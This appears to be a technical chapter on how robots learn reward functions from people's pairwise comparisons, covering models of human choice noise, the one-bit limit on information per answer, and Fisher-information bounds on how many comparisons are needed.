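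Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and starts five steps from its goal. A clip of two steps towards the goal has a shortfall of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and a clip of two steps away from it has a shortfall of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips earn −2, so the standard model predicts that the user is equally likely to choose either, while the shortfall model predicts that the user is more likely to choose the first.

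To test the two models on people, Knox and colleagues taught participants a game about a delivery van on a grid. They presented the rewards as dollar amounts, so they knew which reward function participants were supposed to apply. After removing people who misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The prediction error was 0.57 for the shortfall model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. This means they gave the participants' actual answers probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50%. The shortfall model did better, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

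The researchers then learned reward functions from the same answers. With about 180 or more preferences, both models always produced near-optimal driving. With 18 to 91, the shortfall model did so more often. The summed model also relied on a second batch of pairs that the researchers had collected specifically to improve it. Without that batch, it produced driving worse than random movement. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that many researchers nevertheless train on real people's preferences as if summed reward had produced them.

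For whole trajectories, the objection is weaker. Knox and colleagues show that the two models agree exactly if both trajectories start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. A robot arm putting a can in a bin nearly meets these conditions, but a driving manoeuvre doesn't because the journey continues afterwards, and a passenger may dislike ending up stuck behind a lorry. The designer can partly correct for this by adding a feature for the final position.

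The shortfall model also has drawbacks. The robot has to work out the best behaviour for every set of weights it considers, and the model assumes that users recognise good behaviour when they see it, which is doubtful for newcomers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) accepts that shortfall fits people better but still describes summed reward as appealing, because it is simpler to learn with and much research builds on it.

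### Pairs with the same reward difference

The formula gives the same error rate to every pair with the same Δ. In the car example, following beats overtaking by 0.18, but to see this the passenger must weigh a loss of speed against a gain in distance. A trajectory that is 0.13 better on both features also wins by 0.18, with nothing to weigh, so she would probably make fewer mistakes on that pair. A robot that uses one error rate for both would then underestimate her errors on trade-offs and overestimate them on clear wins. Errors on trade-offs do the most harm because those are the questions that reveal her weights.

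Another criticism is that Luce's rule gives every option its own share of the probability, so adding near-copies of one option lowers the predicted probability of the rest. Bobu and colleagues tested this by asking people to choose a route around an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. They then showed 37 other people the same left route and three similar routes on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% would go left, but 41% did. Their own model, which gives a trajectory less weight when similar ones are available, predicted 47.5%, which was not statistically significantly different from the observed share.

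This is a serious problem for demonstrations, where a person implicitly chooses among all possible trajectories, many of them nearly identical. It does not affect comparisons in the same way. With only two trajectories, similarity is the same in both directions, so the correction reduces both weights equally and cancels.

People may also exaggerate some outcomes. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies robots moving among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. It replaces average reward with prospect theory, a model of choice in which people give rare bad events too much weight and feel losses more strongly than gains. In preliminary experiments with risk-sensitive users, the robot learned reward functions with substantially lower regret when it used prospect theory. Overweighting rare events matters only when the user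 has to judge uncertain outcomes, not when a passenger watches two finished drives and can see whether the car hit anyone.

### Errors that repeat and reliability that varies

When the robot updates its belief after each answer, it treats the user's errors as independent. But a user who overlooks speed in one comparison will probably overlook it in the next. Suppose the robot assumes the user answers correctly nine times in ten, and one oversight causes three wrong answers. Each answer shifts the odds against the true weights by a factor of 9, and all three shift them by a factor of 729, even though they provide little more evidence than one answer would.

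Assuming a less reliable user limits the damage from wrong answers. If the robot assumes seven correct answers in ten, the three mistakes shift the odds by a factor of about 13. The robot will still lean the wrong way, but later answers can correct it more easily. In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues gave users systematic biases and fitted the assumed reliability, β, to their behaviour. When a user giving demonstrations cared too much about immediate rewards and the most intense moments, a fixed β of 1 led to a regret of 0.37, on a scale where random behaviour scores 1. Fitting β cut this to 0.11, and an exact model of the biases cut it to 0.05. Fitting also helped with comparisons from short-sighted users, but did nothing for demonstrations from over-optimistic ones.

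The standard model also uses one β for all questions, although people tire and some videos are harder to judge. Suppose a user answers half the questions at β = 5 and the other half, when distracted, at β = 1. At Δ = 1 she is right 86% of the time, and a single β of about 1.8 gives the same accuracy. At Δ = 3 that β predicts mistakes on 0.4% of questions, but she errs on 2.4%. A robot using the single β would therefore underestimate how often she errs on easy questions. It could use a different β for each question if it could detect when she was struggling, and a slow response may be one sign.

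### Features the user ignores

The sum w · Φ(ξ) contains every feature, so the model assumes that the user considers all of them in every comparison. Suppose the passenger, with β = 12, considers only speed when she compares overtaking with following. She then picks overtaking 95% of the time, although following is better under her true weights. A robot that assumes she considered every feature will conclude that she values speed more than distance from other cars.

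*Asking Smarter Questions* replaces the single β with a separate value for each feature on each question. The model becomes

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βₗ wₗ dₗ)),

where dₗ is the difference between the two trajectories on feature l. If βₗ is zero, the answer says nothing about that feature, and the robot leaves its weight alone. The robot cannot see what a person is attending to, so it tells her which features to focus on and sets the other values to zero.

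The researchers tested this with 12 people who compared simulated trajectories of a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. They gave participants four objectives, such as keeping the mug upright and staying away from the laptop. When the robot named the feature it was unsure about, it learned a significantly better reward function from ten questions. Participants also found the questions easier and reported a lower workload. However, the researchers assumed that participants followed the instruction and did not measure where their attention went, so the study supports the instruction more directly than it supports the formula.

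Narrow attention also has drawbacks. Some participants felt constrained, and one preferred to balance the objectives without guidance. In simulations where users followed the instruction perfectly, the robot quickly learned about the neglected feature but not how to balance it against the others. In some settings its performance peaked after a few questions and then declined.

### When the robot misjudges β

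A robot that sets β too high underestimates how often the user makes mistakes. If her true β is 1 and the robot assumes 5, she errs on 27% of questions with Δ = 1, but the robot expects her to err on 0.7%. It therefore treats each mistake as strong evidence against the true weights. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability the robot assigns to a wrong answer under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. A higher β also makes the robot more confident in whatever it has concluded.

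Setting β too low mainly slows learning. If the true β is 5 and the robot assumes 1, it needs five consistent answers at Δ = 1 to reach the odds that one answer would justify. It still moves towards the right weights, since a user who never errs always chooses the trajectory with the higher true reward.

The simulations showed the same asymmetry. A robot learned how much a user valued four colours of tile on a grid, using five answers at a time. When users were noisy, a fixed β of 1 led to much higher regret than a fitted one, which did about as well as the true value. When users were more reliable than the robot assumed, regret was hardly any higher. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing low when there is no good estimate of β.

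There are exceptions. When β was set too low, the learned reward values were further from the true ones, even though the robot behaved about as well. A wrong β also made the robot perform worse when it had to choose which kind of feedback to request. In one simulation, users were very reliable at comparisons but poor at demonstrations, and a robot that assumed the same β for both chose poorly between them.

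The harm from a wrong β also depends on whether the length of the weight vector is fixed. Ghosal and colleagues fixed it at 1, so the robot could not compensate for a wrong β. If the length is free, a robot that assumes β = 5 for a user whose β is 1 can learn weights one fifth as long, which predict the same answers and rank trajectories in the same order. With enough comparisons, the mistake then does no harm. It can still distort the robot's estimates early on, when its initial belief about the length outweighs the user's answers. A single length also cannot correct for different errors in β across several kinds of feedback.

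Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five known reward functions. The controls for demonstrating were deliberately slippery. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations, and it helped even more when the robot could choose between the two kinds of feedback. It made little difference for comparisons alone because participants answered almost perfectly, but the comparisons were easy and the researchers had supplied the reward function. A passenger working out her own taste in driving would probably make more mistakes.

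Estimating her β is harder than in the study, because nobody knows her true reward function. The robot can estimate β and the direction of the weights together, though this takes more computation. It can also repeat questions, as Lyu and colleagues did. The lower estimate of their participants' error rate with the plain interface was 12%, which corresponds to a βΔ of about 2. But repetition misses any mistake that a person makes both times, so it makes users look more reliable than they are. The resulting estimate of β is too high, which is more harmful than one that is too low.

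## How much information one answer carries

The robot learns less from each answer when the user makes more mistakes. The information in an answer, measured in bits, depends on how unsure the robot was about what the user would answer and how unsure she was when answering.

### Entropy and information gain

Entropy measures the uncertainty of a belief. If a quantity can take several values with probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

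H = −(P₁ log₂ P₁ + P₂ log₂ P₂ + …).

Entropy is zero when one value is certain and highest when all values are equally likely. In the earlier example with six equally likely candidates, the entropy of the belief was log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. An error-free answer lowered it to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and an answer from the user who is right nine times in ten lowered it to 2.05 bits. These reductions are the 1 bit and 0.53 bits given earlier.

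Some answers raise the entropy. Suppose the robot has two candidates that always predict opposite answers, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the user answers correctly nine times in ten. Given these probabilities, there is an 18% chance that her answer supports the unlikely candidate. Both candidates then end up at 50%, and the entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1. If her answer supports the likely candidate, the entropy falls to about 0.10 bits. On average, the answer lowers the entropy by 0.21 bits.

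Information gain is this average fall:

information gain = H(w) − average H(w given the answer).

The average reduction in uncertainty weights each answer by the probability the robot assigns to it. This average is never negative, although a single answer can leave the robot less certain.

### The robot's uncertainty minus the user's

Using this definition directly takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to work out a new belief for every possible answer to every question it considers. The entropy of a belief over many weights is also hard to compute. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) avoids both problems by rewriting the gain in terms of the answer, which has only two possible values.

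The derivation takes three steps, which *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) sets out in full. Writing both entropies as averages of logarithms gives

information gain = average of log₂ [P(w given answer) / P(w)],

where the average runs over all combinations of weights and answers. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets equals P(answer given w) / P(answer). The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so

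information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer given w).

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the user will choose. The second is the user's own uncertainty, meaning how unpredictable her choice would still be if the robot knew her weights, averaged over the weights the robot considers possible. A question is informative when each candidate set of weights makes one answer very likely, but different sets make different answers likely.

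The first term has to use the whole belief. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) write it using only the robot's single best estimate of the weights, which can give a very different result. Suppose two candidates have probabilities of 51% and 49%, and they predict opposite answers with 95% confidence. Averaged over both candidates, each answer has a probability of about 50%, so the first term is almost 1 bit and the gain is 0.71 bits. If the robot uses only the 51% candidate, both terms are 0.29 bits and the gain appears to be zero.

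### Why one bit is the limit

For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

A comparison has two possible answers, so the entropy of the answer is at most one bit, reached when both answers are equally likely. The expected information gain is this entropy minus the average entropy the answer would still have if the reward function were known. The subtracted term cannot be negative, so the expected gain is at most one bit per comparison, however many features the reward function has. Offering more than two answers would raise this limit.

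An answer carries one bit only if the robot considers both answers equally likely and the user is certain to give the one her weights imply. The noisily rational model always leaves some chance of a mistake, so the information gain can approach one bit but never reach it. The table shows three cases, with a 1% error rate in the second and third.

| Question | Robot's uncertainty | User's uncertainty | Information gain |
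|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical trajectories | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A clear choice whose right answer the robot already knows with 99% confidence | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| A clear choice that splits the belief evenly | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

If the two trajectories are identical, the robot can't predict the user's answer, but neither could anyone who knew her weights perfectly. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) proves that no question is less informative. A choice between a crash and a smooth ride is easy for the user, but the robot learns almost nothing from her answer because it could already predict it. A good question therefore has to be easy for the user to answer and hard for the robot to predict, as Bıyık and colleagues argue in *Asking Easy Questions*.

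The limit applies to the average information per answer, so a surprising answer can provide much more. Suppose there are 100 equally likely candidates for the user's weights, and a question separates one of them from the other 99. If the user never errs, the unlikely answer identifies her weights immediately and provides 6.6 bits, but it has only a 1% chance of occurring. The other answer rules out a single candidate and provides about 0.01 bits. The question therefore provides about 0.08 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for a question that splits the candidates evenly.

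A comparison gives at most one bit of information, but researchers sometimes drop the words "at most". Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues write in the introduction to their 2020 paper that a comparison "only provides 1 bit of information", but in the methods section that it gives at most one. The introduction to their 2023 journal version, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, has "at most 1 bit", as does the description of the APReL library. A computer does need one bit to store which trajectory the user chose, but it would need that bit even if the two videos were identical and her choice revealed nothing about her preferences. Counting 20 answers as 20 bits of knowledge about the user could therefore be a large overestimate.

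### How much mistakes cost

The simplest noisy case has two equally likely candidates that are exact opposites, w and −w. Whichever trajectory is better under one is worse under the other by the same amount. The robot considers both answers equally likely, so the first term is one bit. The user chooses correctly with probability p under either candidate, so the second term is h(p), and

information gain = 1 − h(p).

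The noisily rational model gives p for each value of βΔ. The figures below are calculations under that model, not measurements of people.

| βΔ | Correct answers | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.87 |

An answer from a user who is right 88% of the time carries less than half a bit of information. Information falls faster than accuracy because the robot has no way to identify the wrong answers, so it has to discount all of them. When two trajectories have similar rewards, the question is hard and an answer carries roughly 0.18 × (βΔ)² bits, where Δ is the difference in reward and β measures how consistently the user picks the better trajectory. Halving a small reward difference therefore cuts the information to about a quarter.

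With more candidates, the second term averages over users who find the question easy and users who find it hard. Before the first question in the car example, the robot treats every direction around the circle as equally likely. If β is 12, comparing overtaking with following gains 0.81 bits. Most possible users would almost never answer wrongly, but those near the boundary at 45° or 225° would be close to guessing.

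The repeated pairs in the study by Lyu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much information real answers carry. If the error rate with the plain interface is 12%, the lower estimate, an answer to an evenly balanced question carries 0.47 bits. At the higher estimate of 21%, which assumes pure guessing on 42% of pairs, it carries 0.26 bits. In that second case, a robot that could tell when the user was guessing would gain an average of 0.58 bits per answer, more than twice as much, because it could ignore the guesses and fully trust the rest.

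Simulated users are often more reliable than real people. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) set β so that about 95% of simulated answers agreed with the true reward. If every answer had a 5% chance of being wrong, the answer to a balanced question would carry 0.71 bits. Simulations with such users may make comparisons look more informative than they are with real people.

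All these figures also assume that the robot has the correct value of β for the user. Suppose it uses βΔ = 4 when the true value is 1. It then calculates that the user's answer provides 0.87 bits. The actual effect is the average change in the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the robot assigns to the true weights. This is −0.58 bits, so the answer makes the robot's belief worse on average, whereas with the correct β it would equal the information gain, 0.16 bits. If the true value is 4 and the robot uses 1, it still gains 0.52 of the available 0.87 bits.

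### What the choice leaves out

When the passenger chooses following over overtaking, the robot does not learn how strongly she prefers it. Users at 50° and 135° both prefer following, but the two rewards differ by only 0.06 for the first user and by 0.71 for the second. With β = 12, the first would choose following 68% of the time and the second almost always. One answer therefore makes a strong preference somewhat more likely, but the robot cannot tell from it which kind of user answered.

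The choice also does not reveal her reason. Someone at 90° chooses following because it leaves more room, and someone at 180° because it is slower. The robot needs another question, such as one where the trajectories differ only in speed, to tell these two people apart.

The answer also doesn't determine how either trajectory compares with a third. Users at 60° and 90° both prefer following to overtaking, but the user at 60° prefers following to crawling, while the user at 90° prefers crawling. The passenger might dislike all three, and her choice would not show it.

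Some of this missing information may be visible while she answers. She might hesitate, or laugh at one of the videos. A robot that records only her choice can learn at most one bit, but if it also records her response time or her expression, it has more than two possible observations and can learn more.

### Why a longer video does not raise the limit

A comparison counts as one bit even though the user watches two videos, each of which may take up several megabytes. The videos contain a great deal of information about the car's motion, but the robot generated them, so it learns nothing new about the user from them. Before she answers, its belief about her weights is the same whichever pair it shows. Ellis and colleagues assume this in their derivation, where the weights are independent of the next question given the earlier answers.

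The videos still matter because they determine what the answer is about. As in twenty questions, a carefully worded question can be far more useful than a short one, but the reply is still yes or no. If two trajectories differ in seven features, the answer can change the robot's belief about all seven weights at once, but the total gain is still at most one bit. The answer supports some combinations of weights over others and usually leaves each individual weight uncertain.

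The independence assumption can fail. If the user picks which videos to compare, her selection is evidence of what she cares about. If the trajectories are recordings of her own driving, they are also demonstrations. In both cases, the extra information comes from something she did besides choosing between the two videos.

Videos can also teach the user something. In Lyu and colleagues' study, the participant who saw the robot pick up a fallen can changed his mind about how much collisions mattered. Bıyık and colleagues mention a method that chooses questions partly to show the user what the robot has already learned. This may help the user give better answers later, but it does not add to what the robot learns from the current answer.

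### Information that never changes the driving

The information gain discussed so far measures how much the robot learns about the reward weights, but the passenger cares about how the car drives. Many different weights can lead to the same driving, so the robot can learn more about the weights without changing how it drives.

After three error-free answers in the car example, the user's direction is somewhere between 45° and 90°. On the road with three possible trajectories, following is best up to about 72° and crawling is best above that. If all directions in the 45° to 90° range are equally likely, the robot needs 0.98 bits of information to determine which trajectory is best, compared with about 5.5 bits to find the direction to within one degree.

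The next table compares possible questions for a user who never errs. The last row assumes that she has already chosen following over crawling.

| Question | Bits about the weights | Bits about the best trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Is her direction above or below 67.5°? | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Does she prefer following or crawling? | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Is her direction in the upper or lower half of 45° to 72°? | 1.00 | 0 |

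The robot would ask the first and last questions by showing, for each, a pair of trajectories that splits the range at the appropriate angle. The answer to the first gives slightly more information about the weights, but the answer to the last determines what the car should do. After that, more questions can't improve the driving on this road.

The same information might matter on another road. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same best behaviour in every task, where each task can add its own rewards to the user's. It proves that two functions are equivalent only if they differ by the same constant in every state. A robot that must handle every possible task can therefore ignore very little of the reward function. Houlsby and colleagues give a related reason for measuring information about the parameters: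 the researcher may not know in advance how the robot will use what it learns.

Ellis and colleagues point out that choosing questions by information gain treats a weight that affects only a few trajectories as being as important as one that affects nearly all of them. They propose choosing questions so that the remaining plausible weights agree about behaviour, such as how to rank trajectories. The robot can then stop asking about differences between weights that don't affect the ranking.

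They tested this on simulated users in three settings. In each, the robot asked its questions in one environment and used the learned reward function in another. In one setting, the robot learned where a patient wanted a spoon by showing movements of one robot arm, then applied the reward to a different arm. In another, it learned about writing quality from comments on a veterinary forum and applied what it learned to a philosophy forum. The new method did better than maximizing information about the weights in all three settings, but the researchers scored the results on the same kinds of agreement that their method was designed to improve. The experiments show the benefit of knowing how the robot will use the reward function, but provide less evidence about cases where it asks its questions and acts in the same environment.

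Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues studied the case where the robot only has to find the best trajectory in a fixed environment. Someone fitting a walking exoskeleton, for example, doesn't need to know which of two uncomfortable gaits is worse. Calculating the information gained about the best trajectory was too slow, so they instead required every pair to include the robot's current estimate of the best trajectory. They compared this rule with unrestricted questions in three simulated tasks, using 50 random reward functions for each task and up to 200 questions.

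In a driving task, restricting questions to trajectories the robot already rated highly reduced regret faster at first, but unrestricted questions eventually reached a lower regret. The researchers explain that the restricted method may miss a good trajectory in a region it has wrongly rated as poor. Restricted questions kept regret lower throughout a swimming task with ten features, while both methods did about equally well in a throwing task with two features. Restricting the questions can therefore reduce how many are needed, but this depends on the robot's early reward estimates being roughly right.

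## Why learning from comparisons alone is slow

Each answer gives the robot a fraction of a bit of information about the reward weights. Dividing the number of bits needed to learn the weights by the number of bits per answer gives a first estimate of how many comparisons the robot must ask for. This estimate is too low because answers carry less information as the robot gets closer to the right weights.

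### How many bits the weights require

Let ε be the distance between the learned weights and the user's true weights when both have length 1. With d features, the possible weights form the surface of a sphere, and this surface has d − 1 dimensions because fixing the length removes one. Covering it takes roughly (1/ε)^(d−1) patches of width ε, and the robot has to find the one that contains the user's weights.

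After n comparisons there are at most 2ⁿ possible sequences of answers, so the robot can arrive at no more than 2ⁿ different estimates. It needs at least one for each patch. Ignoring constants, this gives

n ≥ (d − 1) log₂(1/ε).

The limit also applies to a robot that chooses each question based on the earlier answers, because each answer still leads to one of only two next questions.

For seven features and an error of 0.1 (an angle of about six degrees), the formula gives 6 × 3.32, or about 20 error-free answers. Including the constants adds about three more. Real answers carry less than a bit each. When the user is right 88% of the time, the answer to a balanced question carries 0.47 bits, so the robot needs about 42 answers. When the user is right 73% of the time, it carries 0.16 bits, and the robot needs about 125.

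Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, prove a similar limit for estimating a point in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. However the robot chooses its questions, the mean squared error after i answers is at least

d × 2^(−2i/d) / (2πe).

The user in this model prefers items close to an ideal point rather than weighing their features, but the limit depends only on each answer carrying at most one bit. With seven dimensions, reaching a mean squared error of 0.01 takes at least 19 answers, close to the estimate above. At best, the typical error halves every d answers, where d is the number of dimensions.

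If a robot could learn at that pace, comparisons would be reasonably fast. Twenty answers take about four minutes, and another 20 would cut the error from 0.1 to 0.01.

### Close calls

To keep halving the error, the robot needs questions that split the remaining candidates. Once those candidates lie near the true weights, any pair of trajectories that splits them is nearly a tie for the user. Suppose the feature lists of two trajectories differ by a vector x of length D. If a candidate v within ε of the true weights w gives both trajectories the same reward, then v · x = 0. The user's reward difference is then w · x = (w − v) · x, which is at most εD.

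After three answers from the passenger at 60°, the robot has narrowed her direction to between 45° and 90°. To split this range at 67.5°, it could show her two trajectories, one of which is better by 1 on speed and worse by 0.41 on distance from other cars. Her reward difference is 0.14, and with β = 12 she answers wrongly 16% of the time. Later the robot may need to determine whether her direction is above or below 62°. Even with the most different trajectories that the feature scales allow, a gain of 1 in speed and a loss of 0.53 in distance, her reward difference is only 0.04, and she answers wrongly 38% of the time.

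The information in a near-tie shrinks with the square of the reward difference, so halving the remaining error cuts the information per answer to about a quarter. If βD is 4 and the remaining error is 0.1, then βΔ is at most 0.4 and an answer carries at most about 0.03 bits. The estimates of 42 and 125 answers assumed far more, 0.47 and 0.16 bits per answer respectively.

Canal and colleagues find the same pattern. They prove that an evenly balanced question provides at least a certain amount of information, which grows with the user's reliability and with the spread of the robot's belief in the direction the question tests. This guaranteed minimum shrinks as the belief narrows.

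### A limit set by the user's mistakes

Fisher information makes this precise. It measures how sharply the probabilities of the answers change when the weights change slightly. Let p be the probability that the user picks the first trajectory, and let y be 1 if she picks it and 0 if she doesn't. Under the noisily rational model, the logarithm of the probability of her answer changes with the weights at the rate β(y − p)x. Averaging the square of this rate over her possible answers gives the Fisher information from one comparison, a matrix:

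I = β² p(1 − p) x xᵀ.

The factor p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, which it reaches when the user is equally likely to choose either trajectory. The information from one answer, summed over all directions, is therefore at most β²D²/4, where D is now the largest feature difference the robot can show. For n answers, the total is at most nβ²D²/4.

The Cramér–Rao inequality, a standard result in statistics, says that the variance of an unbiased estimate in any direction is at least the reciprocal of the information about that direction. With k free directions, the robot does best by spreading its information evenly, so each direction gets at most nβ²D²/(4k). Each then contributes at least 4k/(nβ²D²) to the squared error, and all k together give

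squared error ≥ 4k² / (nβ²D²).

The number of directions enters twice because more features mean more weights to learn and fewer answers for each.

Seven features leave six free directions once the length of the weight vector is fixed. If βD = 4, a user would be right 98% of the time when the largest feature difference lay entirely along her weights. The bound on the squared error after n answers is then 9/n. A cosine similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a squared error of 0.2, so reaching it takes about 45 answers.

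| Error ε | Cosine similarity | Error-free answers (counting bits) | Answers with βD = 4 (Fisher bound) | Time at 12 s each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 7 | 45 | 9 minutes |
| 0.20 | 0.98 | 14 | 225 | 45 minutes |
| 0.10 | 0.995 | 20 | 900 | 3 hours |
| 0.05 | 0.999 | 26 | 3,600 | 12 hours |

The times are for the noisy user. Without errors, halving the error costs six more answers. With them, it multiplies the total by four.

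The bound assumes that the estimate is unbiased and that the robot has no prior knowledge. A biased estimate can do better for some people. A robot that always guesses 60° has no error for this passenger, without asking her anything, but it is wrong about everyone else. Useful prior knowledge, such as the fact that nobody likes collisions, adds a fixed amount of information, which matters more at 45 answers than at 900. The figure of 45 is also rough because the derivation treats a curved surface as flat, which is inaccurate for large errors. The calculation also assumes that the user's errors are independent and that the robot knows β, both of which make the robot's task easier.

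The argument depends mostly on the value of βD. If it were 8, an error of 0.1 would take 225 answers instead of 900. For the passenger, with two features and β = 12, βD can be as high as 17, and the bound falls below two answers. For someone equally reliable with seven features, each ranging from 0 to 1, the bound is 14 answers, below the counting argument's minimum of 20. By this measure, comparisons are slow only if people are much less reliable than the passenger.

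The lower estimate of the error rate in the study by Lyu and colleagues corresponds to a βΔ of about 2, which suggests that they are. With seven features and randomly oriented pairs, the typical reward difference is the length of the feature difference divided by √7. If a typical βΔ is 2, β times that length would be about 5.3, and the bound for an error of 0.1 would be about 510 answers. This is a crude extrapolation from one study of one task, but it puts the bound in the hundreds.

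### Why better questions cannot restore the halving

The Fisher bound already assumes excellent questions, in which every pair has the largest possible feature difference and is a tie under the user's true weights, and the pairs cover all directions equally. The robot would have to know the weights to ask such questions from the start. Choosing questions well can bring it closer to the bound and save many answers early on, but it cannot restore repeated halving as long as the user's errors are concentrated near ties.

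Repeating each question and taking the majority answer does not help either, because the number of repeats needed for a reliable majority roughly quadruples each time the reward difference between the two trajectories halves. Some earlier methods that Canal and colleagues use as baselines take this approach.

People probably err more on close calls, as the noisily rational model assumes. If the user were instead right nine times in ten on every question, however close, each balanced question would provide 0.53 bits at any stage. The robot would then need about 38 answers to reach an error of 0.1 and another 38 to reach 0.01.

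The robot could also raise D by showing trajectories that differ more. Doubling D cuts the required answers to a quarter if β stays the same. But physics limits how much a car's trajectories can differ, and people may judge very different trajectories less reliably. Canal and colleagues account for this second possibility with three versions of their noise model. In the first, greater differences make answers more informative. In the second, the user's reliability falls just enough to cancel that benefit. In the third, reliability eventually falls faster, so comparing very different items is less informative than comparing moderately different ones. How quickly a robot can learn depends heavily on which version fits people watching robots, and finding that out requires experiments.

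The user may also not need an error as small as 0.1. Suppose the feature lists of all possible trajectories fill a ball. The robot's plan then falls short of the best one by (1 − cosine similarity)/2 of the gap between the best and worst trajectories. At a cosine similarity of 0.9 the loss is 5%, and the 855 further answers needed to reach 0.995 would reduce it to 0.25%. Few passengers would spend three hours answering questions for that improvement. Real choices are often less smooth. When a car must either overtake or follow, for example, a small error in the weights can change the whole manoeuvre. But 45 answers may be enough for many purposes.

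Each participant in the study by Basu and colleagues answered 20 plain comparisons about seven features. With βD = 4, the bound on the squared error is 0.45, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.78.

### Scores slow down in the same way

Asking for richer answers does not necessarily remove the delay, because noise causes so much of it. Shah and colleagues prove this for scoring items instead of comparing them. In their theorem, d is the number of items to be judged, not the number of features, and each item has its own unknown quality. People give n answers, spread evenly over the items when scoring or over the pairs when comparing.

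If people score, each item receives n/d scores. Averaging them gives a mean squared error per item of

dσ²/n,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one score. If people compare, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ in each comparison, the error of the best method in the worst case lies between

0.0008κ × dσ²/n and (5/κ²) × dσ²/n.

With both comparing and scoring, the squared error per item therefore halves when the number of answers n doubles, and doubles when the number of items d doubles. Summed over all items, the squared error is proportional to d²/n, as in the Fisher bound. The two methods differ only in their noise and constants.

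The symbol κ describes the most unequal pair of items. If no item's quality is further than B from zero, the largest possible difference is 2B, and

κ = Φ(2B/σ) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ)).

κ is the chance of judging the most unequal pair correctly times the chance of judging it wrongly. It is 1/4 when all the items are equally good and approaches zero as the range of quality grows. For B = σ/2, people would judge that pair correctly 84% of the time, and κ would be 0.13. The lower and upper limits on the error then differ by a factor of more than two million. The theorem establishes how the error scales, but its constants are too loose to help anyone choose between comparing and scoring for a particular task.

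Shah and colleagues (2015) narrow the gap between the upper and lower limits on the error to a constant factor for a given range of quality. Both theorems cover only pairs chosen in advance, not questions that depend on earlier answers. Even then, some choices of pairs produce much smaller errors than others, depending on how the comparisons link the items.

Suppose the passenger could report a number for how much better one ride was, with the same random error that affects her choices. Under the noisily rational model, that number would carry β²/3 units of Fisher information about the reward difference. Her choice alone carries β²/4 when the trajectories are tied, or three-quarters as much, so numerical reports would reduce the 900 answers in the table to 675. A choice loses much more information on easy questions. When she is right 98% of the time, her choice carries only about 5% of the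 information in the number, because she gives the same answer whether one ride is clearly better or far better.

People do not report numbers with the same noise as they make comparisons. When Shah and colleagues fitted their models to data from their seven crowd-work experiments, comparisons gave better estimates on the tasks where their noise was low enough. They recommend collecting a few answers of each kind on items whose true values are known, measuring the noise, and then choosing between the two. This advice is sensible for distances between cities but hard to follow for a passenger's taste in driving, which has no known values.

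Learning from a person's pairwise comparisons is slower than learning from an ideal user who never errs, but it isn't necessarily slower than learning from the same person's numerical scores.

### When one answer is almost certain

Close calls slow the robot's learning because the user errs so often, but lopsided pairs also slow it because she almost never errs. Suppose she compares a mediocre ride with a terrible one, and a good ride with the same terrible one. With βΔ = 5 for the mediocre ride and 6 for the good one, she prefers them to the terrible ride 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, respectively. The robot could learn which of the two is better only by counting her rare mistakes, and it would need about 2,000 answers for each ride to separate the two rates by two standard errors. If she instead compares the good ride directly with the mediocre one, βΔ is 1 and she chooses the good ride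 73% of the time. About 15 answers are enough to separate that rate from 50% by the same margin.

Mathematical guarantees have to cover the worst case, so many of them grow exponentially with the range of rewards. For the logistic choice model, the upper limit that Shah and colleagues prove contains the factor

1.37 × (e^(B/σ) + e^(−B/σ))⁴.

This is about 120 when B/σ is 1, about 4,400 when it is 2 and about 225,000 when it is 3. It shows how many answers would be enough in the worst case, and well-chosen pairs may need far fewer. Some dependence on the range is unavoidable, because Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error is unbounded when the range is unbounded.

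Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, encounter the same problem in robots that learn by trial and error. They use κ for nearly the reverse quantity, the reciprocal of the choice curve's slope at its flattest point, so their κ is large when the range is large. The number of answers their guarantee requires grows with κ²d²/ε², where d is the number of features at each step and ε is the permitted loss of reward.

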